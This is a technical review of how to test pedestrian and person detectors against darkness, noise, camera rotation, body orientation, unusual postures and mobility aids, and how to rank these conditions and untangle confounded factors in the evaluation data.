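In a common model, *n* is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance *a·gL* + σ². The first term represents shot noise, which arises because the number of photons reaching the sensor varies randomly. The second term is read noise, which the electronics add even in complete darkness. Photographers measure lost light in stops, where each stop halves the light, so a gain of *g* is a loss of −log₂ *g* stops.

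*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) uses a simulation of this kind, with a slight blue tint, to test person detectors for search-and-rescue drones. Its middle level has a gain of 0.13 (a loss of 2.9 stops) and read noise of σ = 0.018. The table applies these values to the boy (grey value 50), the wall (60) and the window (200), leaving out shot noise and the tint. For contrast scaling it uses *k* = 0.45 and an image mean of 84.

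| Version | Boy | Wall | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| Contrast scaled by 0.45 | 69 | 73 | 136 |
| Finished image multiplied by 0.4 | 20 | 24 | 80 |
| Linear gain of 0.13, no noise | 20 | 24 | 79 |
| Linear gain of 0.13, one σ of noise either way | 0 to 45 | 0 to 46 | 70 to 87 |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the boy still differs from the wall by four grey levels. With noise, the values of single pixels on the boy and on the wall span almost the same range. In linear values, the boy and the wall differ by 0.0018, a tenth of the read noise. Averaging over 100 pixels would reduce the noise to about the size of this difference, so a large, plain coat may remain detectable after its outline is lost, but a small, distant person doesn't cover enough pixels for this.

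### Why darkening a finished image is too easy

The third and fourth rows are nearly identical, so multiplying the finished image by 0.4 gets the average brightness right, but it leaves out the noise. A well-exposed daytime photograph contains little noise, and darkening it shrinks that noise along with the signal. A real night image has less signal but about the same read noise, which makes faint outlines harder to recover.

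Real night images also differ from darkened daytime images in clipping. Headlights can exceed the sensor's maximum value and turn part of the image plain white, including anyone standing in the glare. A darkened daytime image has no such glare, and its white areas become grey. Real shadows may also fall below the smallest value the camera can record.

In the dark, a real camera may also amplify the signal, which amplifies the noise too, or keep the shutter open longer. During an exposure of 1/30 of a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres. If that person is 80 pixels tall in the image, the movement smears the outline over about two pixels. A night image can therefore have normal brightness and still be noisy and blurred, and a test that only changes brightness wouldn't reproduce the noise or the blur.

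### What "level 3" means

Many tests use ready-made software with five severity levels per type of damage. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much these levels actually change an image. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which uses the mean squared difference between the original and degraded pixels (MSE):

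$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

A lower PSNR means more damage, and a fall of 6 decibels doubles the typical pixel error. At level 3, the contrast operation from ImageNet-C, a widely used set of image corruptions, has a PSNR of 14.4 decibels, a typical error of about 48 grey levels. Level 3 of "darken" in a set made for image-quality research has a PSNR of 24.0 decibels, or about 16 grey levels. A detector may therefore do better on "darken" only because the images are less damaged.

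Higher levels aren't always harder either. In the picture-quality set, levels 1, 2 and 4 of "linear contrast change" nearly destroy the image, while levels 3 and 5 hardly alter it. This is probably a software fault, and it means recall wouldn't fall steadily as the level rises. Testers should therefore report the factor *k* or the loss in stops, and measure the grey difference at the pedestrian's outline after each step. PSNR covers the whole image, so it can miss a change that affects the visibility of only one person.

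### Road pedestrians at night

In *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) compare day and night fairly cleanly, because both sets of images come from EuroCity Persons and have the same kind of annotation. They tested a two-stage detector from the Pedestron library and the one-stage YOLO26x, both trained on EuroCity's daytime images. They then trained each detector further on 4,000 real night images. The table gives log-average miss rates in percent.

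| Group and detector | Day | Night | Night, after night training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Pedestron | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Everyone, YOLO26x | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| "Reasonable" subset, Pedestron | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| "Reasonable" subset, YOLO26x | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Occluded, Pedestron | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| Occluded, YOLO26x | 22 | 36 | 28 |

For clearly visible people of reasonable size, the miss rate more than doubles at night. YOLO26x's miss rate rises by the most percentage points for occluded people, which is a reason to test occlusion and darkness together. Further training reverses much of the increase, but both detectors still have a miss rate of 7% in the "reasonable" subset, compared with 4% by day. Some of the remaining gap may be because the day and night images show different people.

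Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, found larger losses. They trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes from the BDD100K dataset and tested them on fog, rain, snow and night images from the ACDC dataset. Average precision for people fell by 35–49% at night, compared with 21–27% in rain, 9–13% in fog and 1–11% in snow. These are relative falls, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the table above.

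The change of dataset could cause part of the loss at night, because the cameras and streets changed along with the light. However, the snow images also come from ACDC, and detection of people suffered much less there, so the change of dataset probably doesn't explain most of the loss. The night images contained 829 people, enough for a drop of this size to be more than chance.

Low light mostly causes detectors to miss people rather than raise false alarms. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best daytime scores, recall for people fell from 55% by day to 36% at night, while precision fell only from 75% to 74%. *MobileOcc* (2025), a dataset recorded by a mobile robot, reports the same pattern from a manual check of 300 frames that included night scenes.

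Detection scores may not reveal this. Mahin and colleagues also calculated the expected calibration error, which compares the scores of the returned boxes with the share of those boxes that are correct. For YOLO11m it improved slightly at night, from 0.021 to 0.014. The calculation leaves out people the detector didn't box, so a detector can be well calibrated while it misses most of the people in the street.

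### Drone detectors in simulated darkness

*AegisBench* shows how severe the losses can become. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors of different design on clear aerial images, then tested them under nine simulated conditions, each at three levels of severity. They set each detector's score threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as an operator would have to during a search. The table gives recall on SARD, a set of staged rescue scenes with 1,097 people in the test images.

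| Loss of light | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 89% | 89% |
| 1.6 stops | 42% | 26% | 18% |
| 2.9 stops | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 4.5 stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three also found nobody at 4.5 stops on HERIDAL, a set of wilderness images taken from higher up. Finding none of the 1,097 people on SARD puts the 95% upper bound on recall at about 0.3%, or somewhat higher because many of the images are neighbouring video frames. Average precision, which covers all thresholds, was also 1% or less, so the fixed threshold does not explain the failures.

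Under simulated rain, the same detectors lost at most 11% of their recall on SARD, but on HERIDAL the heaviest rain reduced recall to 6% or less. The simulation scales streak length with image size, so the streaks are about 19 pixels long on SARD and 120 on HERIDAL, although most people are a similar size in pixels in both. The 11% loss is therefore weak evidence of how rain would affect detection on a road camera, where the ratio of streak length to person size differs from both datasets.

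The result of zero in darkness doesn't apply directly to real roads either. At the darkest level, a white surface has a linear value of 0.045 and the read noise is 0.028, so even white clothing is badly affected. Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare this level to dim dusk and leave open whether the loss of brightness, the noise or the blue tint causes the drop to zero. A road camera at dusk would normally adjust its exposure, and street lamps and headlights would illuminate some of the pedestrians. Night tests of whole vehicles include that light, which darkened daytime images lack. The real road results above are bad but far from zero.

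Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one of their detectors on 300 real night images taken by drones over cities, and it found 2 of the 759 people in them. They had no matching daytime images, so the unfamiliar streets may explain part of the failure.

Two findings are more likely to apply to roads. In most conditions, the remaining boxes still fitted the people well, so the usual failure was a missing box rather than a misplaced one. If a detector misses everyone in an image, its output is the same as for an empty street. The method can also be used on roads. It measures loss of light in stops and keeps the threshold and the people the same at every level.

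### Why an earlier study found no effect of contrast

An analysis of missed pedestrians in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) had suggested the opposite. It examined Checkerboards, then the best detector on the Caltech benchmark. Checkerboards filtered maps of edges and colours and classified the results with a large set of decision trees rather than a deep network. At one false alarm per ten images, it missed 148 people, many of them small or occluded.

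Small pedestrians were often blurred and either too bright or too dark, so Zhang and colleagues suspected that poor image quality was lowering detection scores. They measured size, blur and contrast for each detection and found no apparent link between a low score and either blur or low contrast. They concluded that small pedestrians were hard to detect because they covered so few pixels.

The definitions of contrast explain part of the conflict with the later results. The main text of the 2016 article doesn't explain how contrast was calculated, and a measure over the whole box could miss a faint outline. Darkness also adds noise, which a contrast figure doesn't separate from real detail. Detection rates can differ widely even when contrast is nearly the same. In *AegisBench*, the heaviest smoke and dust reduce whole-image contrast to 0.048 and 0.049, yet YOLOv11 found 41% of people on HERIDAL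 in the smoke and 10% in the dust.

George and colleagues describe Caltech as dominated by daytime or otherwise favourable light. If nearly all its pedestrians contrast with their background more than the detector needs, their scores won't depend on contrast, even if the detector would fail in the dark. A person who receives no box also has no score, which could remove some of the hardest cases from the analysis.

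Training data explain part of the later losses, since daytime images are much easier to find. *NightSteps* (2026) counts only three night clips among the 347 in JAAD, a dataset for predicting whether pedestrians will cross, and none in a similar dataset called PIE. In the experiment by George and colleagues, night training removed between about half and all of the increase in miss rate. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained their detectors on the two milder levels of simulated darkness and raised recall at the darkest level from zero to between 6% and 19%. But this training helped little on the real night images, where the retrained YOLOv11 found only 4 of the 759 people.

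The type of detector may also contribute to the conflict. Edge maps like those in Checkerboards commonly divide each edge's strength by the average edge strength around it, so a faint outline against a plain wall can count almost as much as a strong one. That would make the detector less sensitive to low contrast in a clean image, but it would also amplify noise in a dark one. This explanation is untested because none of these experiments ran Checkerboards and a deep network on the same night images. The differences in definitions and data have better support and are probably enough to explain most of the conflict.

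## Testing rotation, body orientation and posture

A person in full view and good light can still be hard to detect because of their posture or the direction they face. "Rotation" has three meanings here, and each needs its own test. Testers rotate photographs to imitate a tilted camera. They study the direction people face by sorting real pedestrians by their annotated angle or by turning simulated ones in place. Tests of leaning and falling require pictures of people in those postures, and such pictures are scarce.

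### Why networks don't handle tilt automatically

A convolutional network, the kind that runs small filters over an image, copes with a shifted pedestrian by construction but not with a rotated one. Write *f* for the image, *k* for a filter, ∗ for running the filter over the image, *T* for a shift and *R* for a rotation:

$$T(f*k)=(Tf)*k,\qquad R(f*k)=(Rf)*(Rk)$$

Shifting the image shifts a filter's response. Rotating the image would give the same response, rotated, only if the filter rotated too, but its weights are fixed after training.

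When an image is rotated, the response of a filter for upright edges, such as the side of a leg, falls roughly with the cosine of the angle, to 94% at 20°, 71% at 45° and nothing at 90°. Later layers respond to arrangements of parts, such as a head above shoulders, and these arrangements change faster with rotation. If a pedestrian is 120 pixels tall, a rotation of 3° moves the head 6 pixels sideways relative to the feet, which is less than half a step in a final feature map with steps of 16 pixels. A rotation of 20° moves the head 41 pixels, or about two and a half steps.

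A network can still learn to detect tilted people if its training images include them. Cars are nearly level most of the time, so ordinary street images taken from them show few tilted people. *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019), a survey, calls adding rotated training images the most straightforward remedy. It also mentions using separate detectors for each orientation, and training rules that keep a network's features the same when an object turns.

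Recent networks can still be sensitive to rotation. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested models that estimate camera positions from several photographs of a scene. Turning three of twelve photographs sideways lowered accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.36 for the most sensitive model and 0.03 for the most robust. These models don't detect pedestrians, but such different losses are a good reason to measure each detector instead of assuming a typical loss.

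### Rotating the image in steps

The tester rotates each photograph clockwise and anticlockwise, for example by 2°, 5°, 10° and 20°, and runs the detector on every version at the same score threshold. Rotation leaves black triangles in the corners, which may affect the detector's output, so the tester needs to crop the image. For a photograph of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the largest centred crop of the same shape that avoids the triangles at 20° has 65% of the original width and height. The tester should use this crop at every angle, including 0°, and count only people who are inside it in every version.

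Rotation also blurs the image slightly, because the new pixels fall between the old ones. Rotating a copy by the same angle and back gives a control image that is blurred but not tilted.

The true boxes need recomputing as well. Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection*, describe the usual shortcut, which rotates the old box and draws an upright box around its corners. They propose rotating the largest ellipse that fits inside the old box instead. For a box of width *w* and height *h* and an angle θ of up to 90°, the new widths are:

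$$W_{\text{corners}}=w\cos\theta+h\sin\theta,\qquad W_{\text{ellipse}}=\sqrt{w^2\cos^2\theta+h^2\sin^2\theta}$$

Swapping *w* and *h* gives the new heights. At 20°, the 40 by 120 pixel box from the earlier example becomes 56 by 114 with the ellipse method and 79 by 126 with the corner method. If the ellipse is right, a perfect detection has an IoU of only 0.64 with the corner box, so a slightly misplaced detection can count as a miss. A tester who has a mask can rotate it and draw a new box around it instead of guessing.

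Kalra and colleagues used masks to score detectors on rotated COCO images. They had trained all the detectors with rotated images, but used different methods to recompute the boxes. The table gives average precision in percent over all COCO object classes.

| Boxes used in training | 0° | 10° | 20° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner method | 35.2 | 28.4 | 22.3 | 18.5 |
| Ellipse method, with a training rule that tolerates uncertain boxes | 39.3 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 32.7 |

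Even the better detector loses a sixth of its average precision at 30°, and the detector trained on corner boxes loses almost half. Part of this loss comes from looser boxes rather than missed objects. The figures cover 80 classes, so they don't give recall for pedestrians alone. There seems to be no published curve of recall against camera tilt for current road-pedestrian detectors.

A curve of average precision against rotation angle is more useful than a single number. *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box* (2017), which is about objects seen from above, summarises sensitivity to image rotation by the standard deviation of average precision across angles. The standard deviation doesn't show at which angles performance falls. A detector that is steady up to 10° and then gets much worse may be acceptable on a car but not on a motorcycle, which leans much further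 in bends.

A detector that predicts a person's height and always sets the width to 0.41 times that height will fail at large rotation angles, even if its network responds to the person, because none of its boxes can fit a strongly tilted person. For a person whose original box has those proportions, the best possible IoU at 45° is about 0.47 by the ellipse method, so recall at the usual minimum IoU of 0.5 is zero. Recomputing recall with a lower minimum IoU shows whether the detector responded to the person at all.

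### Camera tilt and people on the ground

The angle of a person's body in an image is the camera's tilt plus the person's own lean. Rotating the image by a few degrees imitates fairly well the tilt caused by a sloping road, a fast bend or a badly mounted camera. Larger rotations can't simulate a person falling, because they rotate the street as well.

To distinguish camera tilt from a person's lean in a real photograph, the tester needs to know which way is up. A tilt sensor or the lines of buildings can show this, but people's bodies are a poor guide. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) compared the direction from ankles to pelvis with a vertical that a network estimated from the surroundings. The two directions were sometimes nearly opposite in images with kneeling or bent-over workers.

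### Side views, closed legs and straight arms

A simulator allows the cleanest comparison of body orientations, since the tester can turn the same figure through a full circle while keeping the street and the light the same. The largest set of results, however, comes from real photographs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used the same eight detectors and 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall, as in their comparison of hidden joints. Five of the detectors are specialised for pedestrians, and three are versions of YOLOv12, one of which was further trained on CityPersons.

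They sorted the pedestrians by body orientation and the joint-angle labels for legs and elbows, then subtracted one group's miss rate from the other's. The table gives averages over the eight detectors at a score threshold of 0.25. The group miss rates are calculated from the published gaps, the group sizes and the overall miss rate of 22.5%.

| Comparison | Miss rates | Average gap | Range across detectors | Average Cohen's *h* |
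|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs together or apart | 26.6% and 19.8% | 6.8 points | 1.7 to 12.1 | 0.16 |
| Elbows straight or bent | 23.7% and 18.8% | 4.9 points | 2.1 to 7.4 | 0.12 |
| Side or front view | 25.5% and 22.5% | 3.0 points | −0.7 to 6.7 | 0.07 |
| Side or back view | 25.5% and 19.2% | 6.3 points | 2.5 to 10.1 | 0.15 |
| Front or back view | 22.5% and 19.2% | 3.3 points | 1.7 to 4.3 | 0.09 |

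"Apart" here includes people with a bent knee. The score threshold strongly affects some of the gaps. With no threshold, F2DNet, a specialised detector, missed people with their legs together 0.9 points more often than people with their legs apart. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap was 10.8 points.

### Statistical significance and effect size

Khoshkdahan and colleagues checked the gaps with a Z-test, which divides the difference between two miss rates by the variation to be expected from chance. For groups of *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> people with miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and a combined miss rate *p*, the usual formula is:

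$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

They report all the differences as significant at the 1% level, meaning that a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if the groups had equal miss rates. With about 61,000 side views and 75,000 front views, a gap of 0.6 points is enough to reach that level. By this formula, even the reversed gap for the larger YOLOv12, which missed people 0.7 points less often from the side than from the front, is significant.

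The formula treats every pedestrian as independent. If people who appear in several images reduced the effective sample to a tenth of its size, the side and front views would have to differ by at least 1.9 points. All the average gaps in the table would still be large enough, but the smallest gaps for single detectors would not.

Cohen's *h* measures the size of a difference without regard to the number of people:

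$$h=2\left|\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

The arcsine gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Miss rates of 47% and 53% give an *h* of 0.12, while 2% and 8% give 0.29, although both pairs are six points apart. By the usual guide, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The average gaps are 0.16 or less, below the threshold for small. Khoshkdahan and colleagues, however, describe values from 0.2 as medium to high.

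A gap with a small *h* can still be dangerous, because the formula doesn't account for where people are. Someone seen from behind is often walking along the pavement, while someone seen from the side is often crossing the road. For every 1,000 people seen from each angle, the detectors miss about 63 more from the side than from behind. Not all of these misses would matter in a moving car, since a person crossing appears in many frames and the detector may find them in the next one.

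Better detectors have a smaller gap in percentage points, but not necessarily in proportion. Cascade R-CNN, the best of the eight, misses about 6.7% of people seen from the side and 4.2% of those seen from behind. The difference is only 2.5 percentage points, but the side-view miss rate is about 60% higher, the largest relative gap among the eight. A test report should therefore give both miss rates as well as the difference.

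### Repeating the comparison on larger pedestrians

Small people in an image are harder to detect, and their joints are harder to label. If side views contained a larger share of distant people, size alone could produce the gap. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparisons on people more than 110 pixels tall, about half the sample. These people are usually closer to the vehicle, so missing them is also more dangerous.

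All the gaps stayed in the same direction. The gap for legs barely changed, at 6.7 points, and the one for elbows rose to 5.5. The side view fell further behind both the front (4.2 points instead of 3.0) and the back (7.7 instead of 6.3). The signs of the published differences are ambiguous, but only this reading makes the three orientation gaps consistent. Khoshkdahan and colleagues call the effect of size negligible, but a fairer description is that small pedestrians didn't cause the gaps and may have partly hidden the one for side views.

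The repeat controls only for a minimum height. People above 110 pixels still vary in size, and a person in profile with arms at their sides covers fewer pixels than someone of the same height seen from the front. Occlusion, contrast and crowding may also differ between the groups. People waiting at a crossing, for instance, tend to have their legs together and to stand in front of one another. In the same dataset, a hidden ankle raised the miss rate by about 23 points. If people with their legs together had hidden ankles 30 percentage points more often than the others, that alone could account for the 6.8-point gap.

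### Rare postures and common ones

Detectors often do worse on cases that are rare in their training data. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2016 that this was why people seen from the side received low scores on the Caltech benchmark, where most pedestrians walk parallel to the car. The newer results offer some support. Further training on CityPersons raised the smaller YOLOv12's gap between side and front views from 0.3 to 4.0 points, and its gap between side and back views from 3.7 to 7.9. The same training halved its gaps for legs and elbows. But this evidence comes from one detector, and part of the change may come from CityPersons' fixed-proportion boxes, which fit a striding person badly in profile.

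Rarity can't explain all of the gaps. Three-quarters of the pedestrians have straight elbows, yet detectors miss them more often than those with bent elbows. Back views are the rarest of the three orientations, at 30.1%, but have the lowest miss rate. These shares describe the test images, and the training sets could differ, but it would be surprising if most people in CityPersons or COCO had an elbow bent by 90° or more.

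A simpler outline is another possible cause. Straight arms merge with the body and closed legs merge with each other, so the figure looks more like a post. Zhang and colleagues found that upright structures were a leading source of false alarms on background, so a detector may learn to give such shapes lower scores. Nobody has tested this explanation on the eight detectors. A tester could do so in a simulator by changing only the arms or legs of the same figure.

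### People who are kneeling, bent over or lying down

Nearly all the people in these comparisons were probably upright, partly because of the 60-pixel minimum height. Suppose a camera 1.4 metres above the road shows a standing adult 20 metres away as 120 pixels tall. If that adult lay across the road at the same distance, they would be about 120 pixels wide and only 20 tall. They would reach the minimum height only within about 7 metres of the camera. Benchmarks that leave out people under 40 or 50 pixels tall also exclude most fallen people, so a test for detecting fallen people should apply its minimum size to the longer side of the bounding box.

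The best recent measurement of how non-upright postures affect detection uses rendered construction sites. Agarwal and colleagues rendered 200 scenes with standing figures, then rendered them again with the same figures in postures taken from footage of real workers, such as kneeling and bending over, keeping the places, cameras and light the same. Their detector, YOLO11s, found 54.6% of the 968 standing figures, and its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for the working postures.

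A kneeling figure is also shorter in the image, so they repeated the comparison with matched box heights, using 130 figures that were clear of other people and the image edges. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole scenes.

| Comparison with standing figures | Change in recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original sizes | −29.2 points | −38.1 to −20.8 |
| Standing figures shrunk to the same height | −17.7 points | −25.6 to −10.2 |
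| Posed figures enlarged to the same height | −24.6 points | −33.3 to −16.4 |

Height therefore explains some of the loss but not most of it. The rest could come from the posture itself or from the body parts it hides. Over the full set, OWLv2, a detector that searches for objects described in words, also did worse on the posed figures, but its results on the 130 were too uncertain to confirm this.

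The size of the loss may not carry over to roads. YOLO11s was fine-tuned on only 200 construction images, and it missed nearly half the standing figures. Replacing the original standing figures with other standing figures raised recall by about 17 points. The choice of digital figure mattered as much as the posture, so a simulated posture test needs to use several figures, and the same ones in every posture.

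Automatic labelling can drop people in these postures from a test set, just as it can drop people who blend into the background. Agarwal and colleagues examined a pipeline that discards people whose joints it can't locate reliably. Using four separate checks, they estimated that kneeling and bent-over workers passed this filter 26% to 66% as often as everyone else. The range is rough because none of the checks had confirmed posture labels for the rejected people. The remedy is again to keep the rejected people in an "unknown" group.

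Published figures for people lying on the ground are easy to misread. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) reports that the best ordinary detector reached an average precision of only 54% in a simulated rescue scene, but the scene contained clothes laid on the ground and no people. Ono's other test used 300 frames of one man on a swing. The smallest version of YOLOv5 scored 76% in this test, compared with 86% in ordinary scenes, while the largest stayed at 98%. This suggests that larger detectors are more robust to unusual postures, but one man in one place is very little evidence. Ono also accepted boxes with an IoU as low as 0.2.

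There seem to be no published recall figures for current road-pedestrian detectors on people lying in the street, or on sitting people as a separate group. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) shows how a tester could collect such images safely by using mannequins. Its dataset, filmed in orchards, includes mannequins falling into the vehicle's path and others already lying along or across it, at different distances and in different outfits. Tall grass hid many of the lying mannequins, so a test on roads should also record the occlusion ratio of fallen people.

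### Wheelchair users and people with walking aids

Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2022) say that people with mobility aids are highly underrepresented or absent in commonly available detection datasets. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a car park and trained seven detectors on the images. YOLOX, the best of the seven for wheelchair users, had an average precision of 89% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 66% for pedestrians without an aid and 16% for cane users, at a minimum IoU of 0.5.

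Each type of pedestrian was a separate class, and the detectors often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, so the 16% doesn't mean that YOLOX failed to see people with canes. A braking system would respond to both classes in the same way, so a safety test should merge them before counting misses.

The 89% result shows that a detector can learn to recognise wheelchair users when its training images include them, but not how well a detector trained on ordinary street images would recognise them. No such figure seems to have been published for current road detectors. The conditions were also easy, since the training and test images came from the same car park on the same day, with the same three wheelchairs. The volunteers were graduate students who don't use mobility aids themselves, and the camera stood on a four-metre pole.

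A useful first step would be to run an existing road detector on these images without further training and compare its recall for wheelchair users and walking people. The high camera would still be a problem, because a car's camera is much lower and parked cars hide more of a wheelchair user from that height. *DiverSim* (Iñiguez de Gordoa, Hormaetxea and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that generates pedestrians with various mobility needs and lets the user set the weather, time of day and crowding. A tester could use a virtual camera at car height, place a wheelchair user and a walking person at the same spot, and compare the results.

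## Ranking the conditions and separating one cause from another

Of the conditions that researchers have compared using the same networks and images, occlusion reduces detection the most. The order of the other conditions is much less certain. Tests of single conditions can't establish it because they used different detectors, datasets and score thresholds. Bayzidi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, measuring all 21 of their candidate factors on the same pedestrians wherever the labels allowed.

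### Twenty-one factors and six networks

The six networks tested all use the same backbone, ResNet-50. Faster R-CNN, FCOS, RetinaNet and SSD300 only draw boxes, while Mask R-CNN also outlines each person and Keypoint R-CNN also locates the joints. All six were trained on the rendered street scenes of KI Absicherung. Five were then trained further on the real images of CityPersons, which lacks the joint labels that Keypoint R-CNN needs. The evaluation covered only people within 50 metres, because the rendered scenes contain many distant pedestrians and distance would have made the effects of the other factors harder to see.

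For each factor, the team plotted a curve of recall against the factor's value and a histogram of how often each value occurs in the training data. A factor counts as "performance limiting" only if recall varies with it regardless of how common its values are in training. Without this rule, bright sunlight could look like a hard condition just because the network had seen few people in it during training.

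Nine factors passed: occlusion, distance, box height, boundary edge strength, background edge strength, the edge strength of the whole image, crowdedness, fog and wet roads. Occlusion had the strongest effect. Contrast, contrast to background and brightness did not pass.

Contrast to background doesn't pick out the people who blend in, because it can be close to zero even for a black coat in front of a white wall. The contrast results therefore don't show that blending in is harmless. Boundary edge strength, which measures how distinct a person's outline is, did pass. In the lowest tenth of its scale, detection fell by 50% on both datasets, although such faint outlines were common in the training images.

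The brightness result does not show how detectors perform at night, because CityPersons contains only daytime images and the darkest setting in the rendered scenes is a low sun. The 21 factors also leave out body orientation and in-plane rotation, and they include posture only through the shape of the bounding box.

### Sixteen factors instead of nine

Smajić, who also worked on the 21-factor study, analysed the same factors, networks and datasets in his master's thesis and kept 16 of the factors. The table compares the conclusions of the two studies. A dash means the real images have no labels for that factor.

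| Factor | Passed in the 21-factor study | Thesis: effect in rendered images | Thesis: effect in real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion ratio | yes | high | high |
| Boundary edge strength | yes | high | high |
| Entropy (variety of grey values in the box) | no | high | high |
| Shape of the box | no | high | high |
| Box height | yes | medium | high |
| Fog | yes | high | – |
| Number of visible pixels | no | none | high |
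| Background edge strength | yes | medium | medium |
| Distance | yes | medium | medium |
| Cut off by the image edge | no | medium | – |
| Crowdedness | yes | medium | none |
| Edge strength of the whole image | yes | low | low |
| Brightness of the person | no | low | none |
| Wet roads | yes | low | – |
| Sky, time of day | no | low | – |
| Contrast, contrast to background, image brightness | no | none | none |
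| Lens flare, darkened image corners | no | none | – |

The thesis's graphs follow a design that Bayzidi made for the joint study, so the thesis is not independent confirmation. But because the thesis and the study share so much, the disagreement over seven factors suggests how much depends on who reads the graphs.

Reading graphs by eye can reveal patterns that a correlation coefficient misses, because the coefficient measures how well a straight line fits. If recall is 50% at low values of a factor, 90% at medium values and 50% at high values, and the three groups are equally large and evenly spaced, the coefficient is zero. Recall follows a somewhat similar pattern for boundary edge strength in the rendered images, rising steeply at first and falling again above 0.3 on the scale. Boundary edge strength had a low coefficient and passed only because Bayzidi and colleagues looked at the curve.

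The drawback is that nobody fixed in advance how large a fall in detection had to be for a given rating. In the rendered images, detection fell by more than 30% both for the brightest people and for people in crowds, but Smajić rated brightness "low" and crowdedness "medium". He kept the shape of the bounding box as one of his four strongest factors, although he attributed at least part of its effect to a lack of training examples with unusual shapes. That is a reason for doubt under the rule about training frequency, and the 21-factor study left this factor out.

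Even occlusion is hard to judge by that rule. Most people in the rendered images are not hidden at all, so recall and the number of training examples fall together as occlusion rises. Smajić also trained nearly all the networks in the thesis without people who were more than 95% hidden, which may contribute to the collapse in recall he found above 90% occlusion. Retraining with more examples of heavily hidden people would show how much of the loss is due to their rarity. Bayzidi and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for the factors they rejected and don't treat those rejections as final.

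The rule is more useful for choosing a remedy than for judging danger. If a detector fails because a condition is rare in its training data, adding images of that condition should help, but until someone adds them, the pedestrians affected are in as much danger as they would be if the failure had another cause.

Smajić proposes replacing the visual judgement with a number by fitting a curve to each graph and treating a small average distance between the points and the curve as a sign of a strong effect. This would not work as described, because a flat line perfectly fits the points for a factor with no effect. A better measure would be the difference in recall between two values of the factor chosen in advance, with its margin of error.

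A ranking also depends on whether it measures the risk to each affected person or the total number of people missed. Suppose one condition affects 2% of pedestrians and raises their miss rate by 50 percentage points, while another affects 40% and raises theirs by 5. The rarer condition is far worse for the people it affects, but it causes 10 extra misses per 1,000 pedestrians, compared with 20 for the common one.

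### When one condition stands in for another

Smajić found that detection was worst under a clear sky and about 5% better under a partly cloudy one. Detectors look for people on the ground, so the sky itself should hardly matter, and Smajić suspects that other factors varied with it. Clear skies may have brought harder shadows or more glare, for example.

Confounding occurs when a condition seems to cause misses because it tends to occur with another condition that does cause them. Suppose a detector finds 95% of near pedestrians and 70% of far ones, whatever their contrast. The test set has 1,000 high-contrast pedestrians, 80% of them near, and 1,000 low-contrast pedestrians, 40% of them near.

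| | Near: found | Far: found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| High contrast | 760 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Low contrast | 380 of 400 | 420 of 600 | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

Low contrast has no effect on recall, although it appears to reduce recall by ten percentage points. An engineer who believed the figure might spend months collecting low-contrast images, whose low contrast would not improve the detector.

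Confounding can also hide a real effect. Suppose now that low contrast reduces recall by ten points at every distance, from 95% to 85% for near people and from 70% to 60% for far ones. If 80% of the low-contrast people are near but only 40% of the high-contrast people are, both groups have a recall of 80%, and contrast appears to have no effect.

A larger test set doesn't help separate one cause from another if its mix of people stays the same. Bayzidi and colleagues point out that a single image can combine several factors, such as crowding and occlusion, and conclude that testers have to evaluate each factor over the whole dataset. This averages out chance but doesn't remove confounding. Their 50-metre limit reduces the effect of distance but doesn't remove it, since a person 10 metres away still appears about five times as tall as one 50 metres away.

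Several of the nine factors probably overlap for this reason. Distance and box height both describe how large a person appears. Background edge strength may partly reflect blur or poor light. Smajić expected busy backgrounds to confuse the detectors, but recall was poor against the smoothest backgrounds, and blur or darkness would smooth both the background and the person.

### Stratifying

The simplest remedy is to stratify the test set, which means dividing it by the suspected confounder, here distance, and comparing recall within each part. In the table above, recall is 95% for near people and 70% for far people in both rows, so the apparent effect of contrast disappears.

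To get one figure per condition, the tester gives every group the same mix of distances. If *r*(*c*, *z*) is the recall for contrast *c* at distance *z*, and *w<sub>z</sub>* is the share of the whole test set at that distance, the adjusted recall is:

$$r_{\text{adj}}(c)=\sum_z w_z\,r(c,z)$$

In the whole set, 60% of the people are near and 40% are far, so the result is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85% for both levels of contrast.

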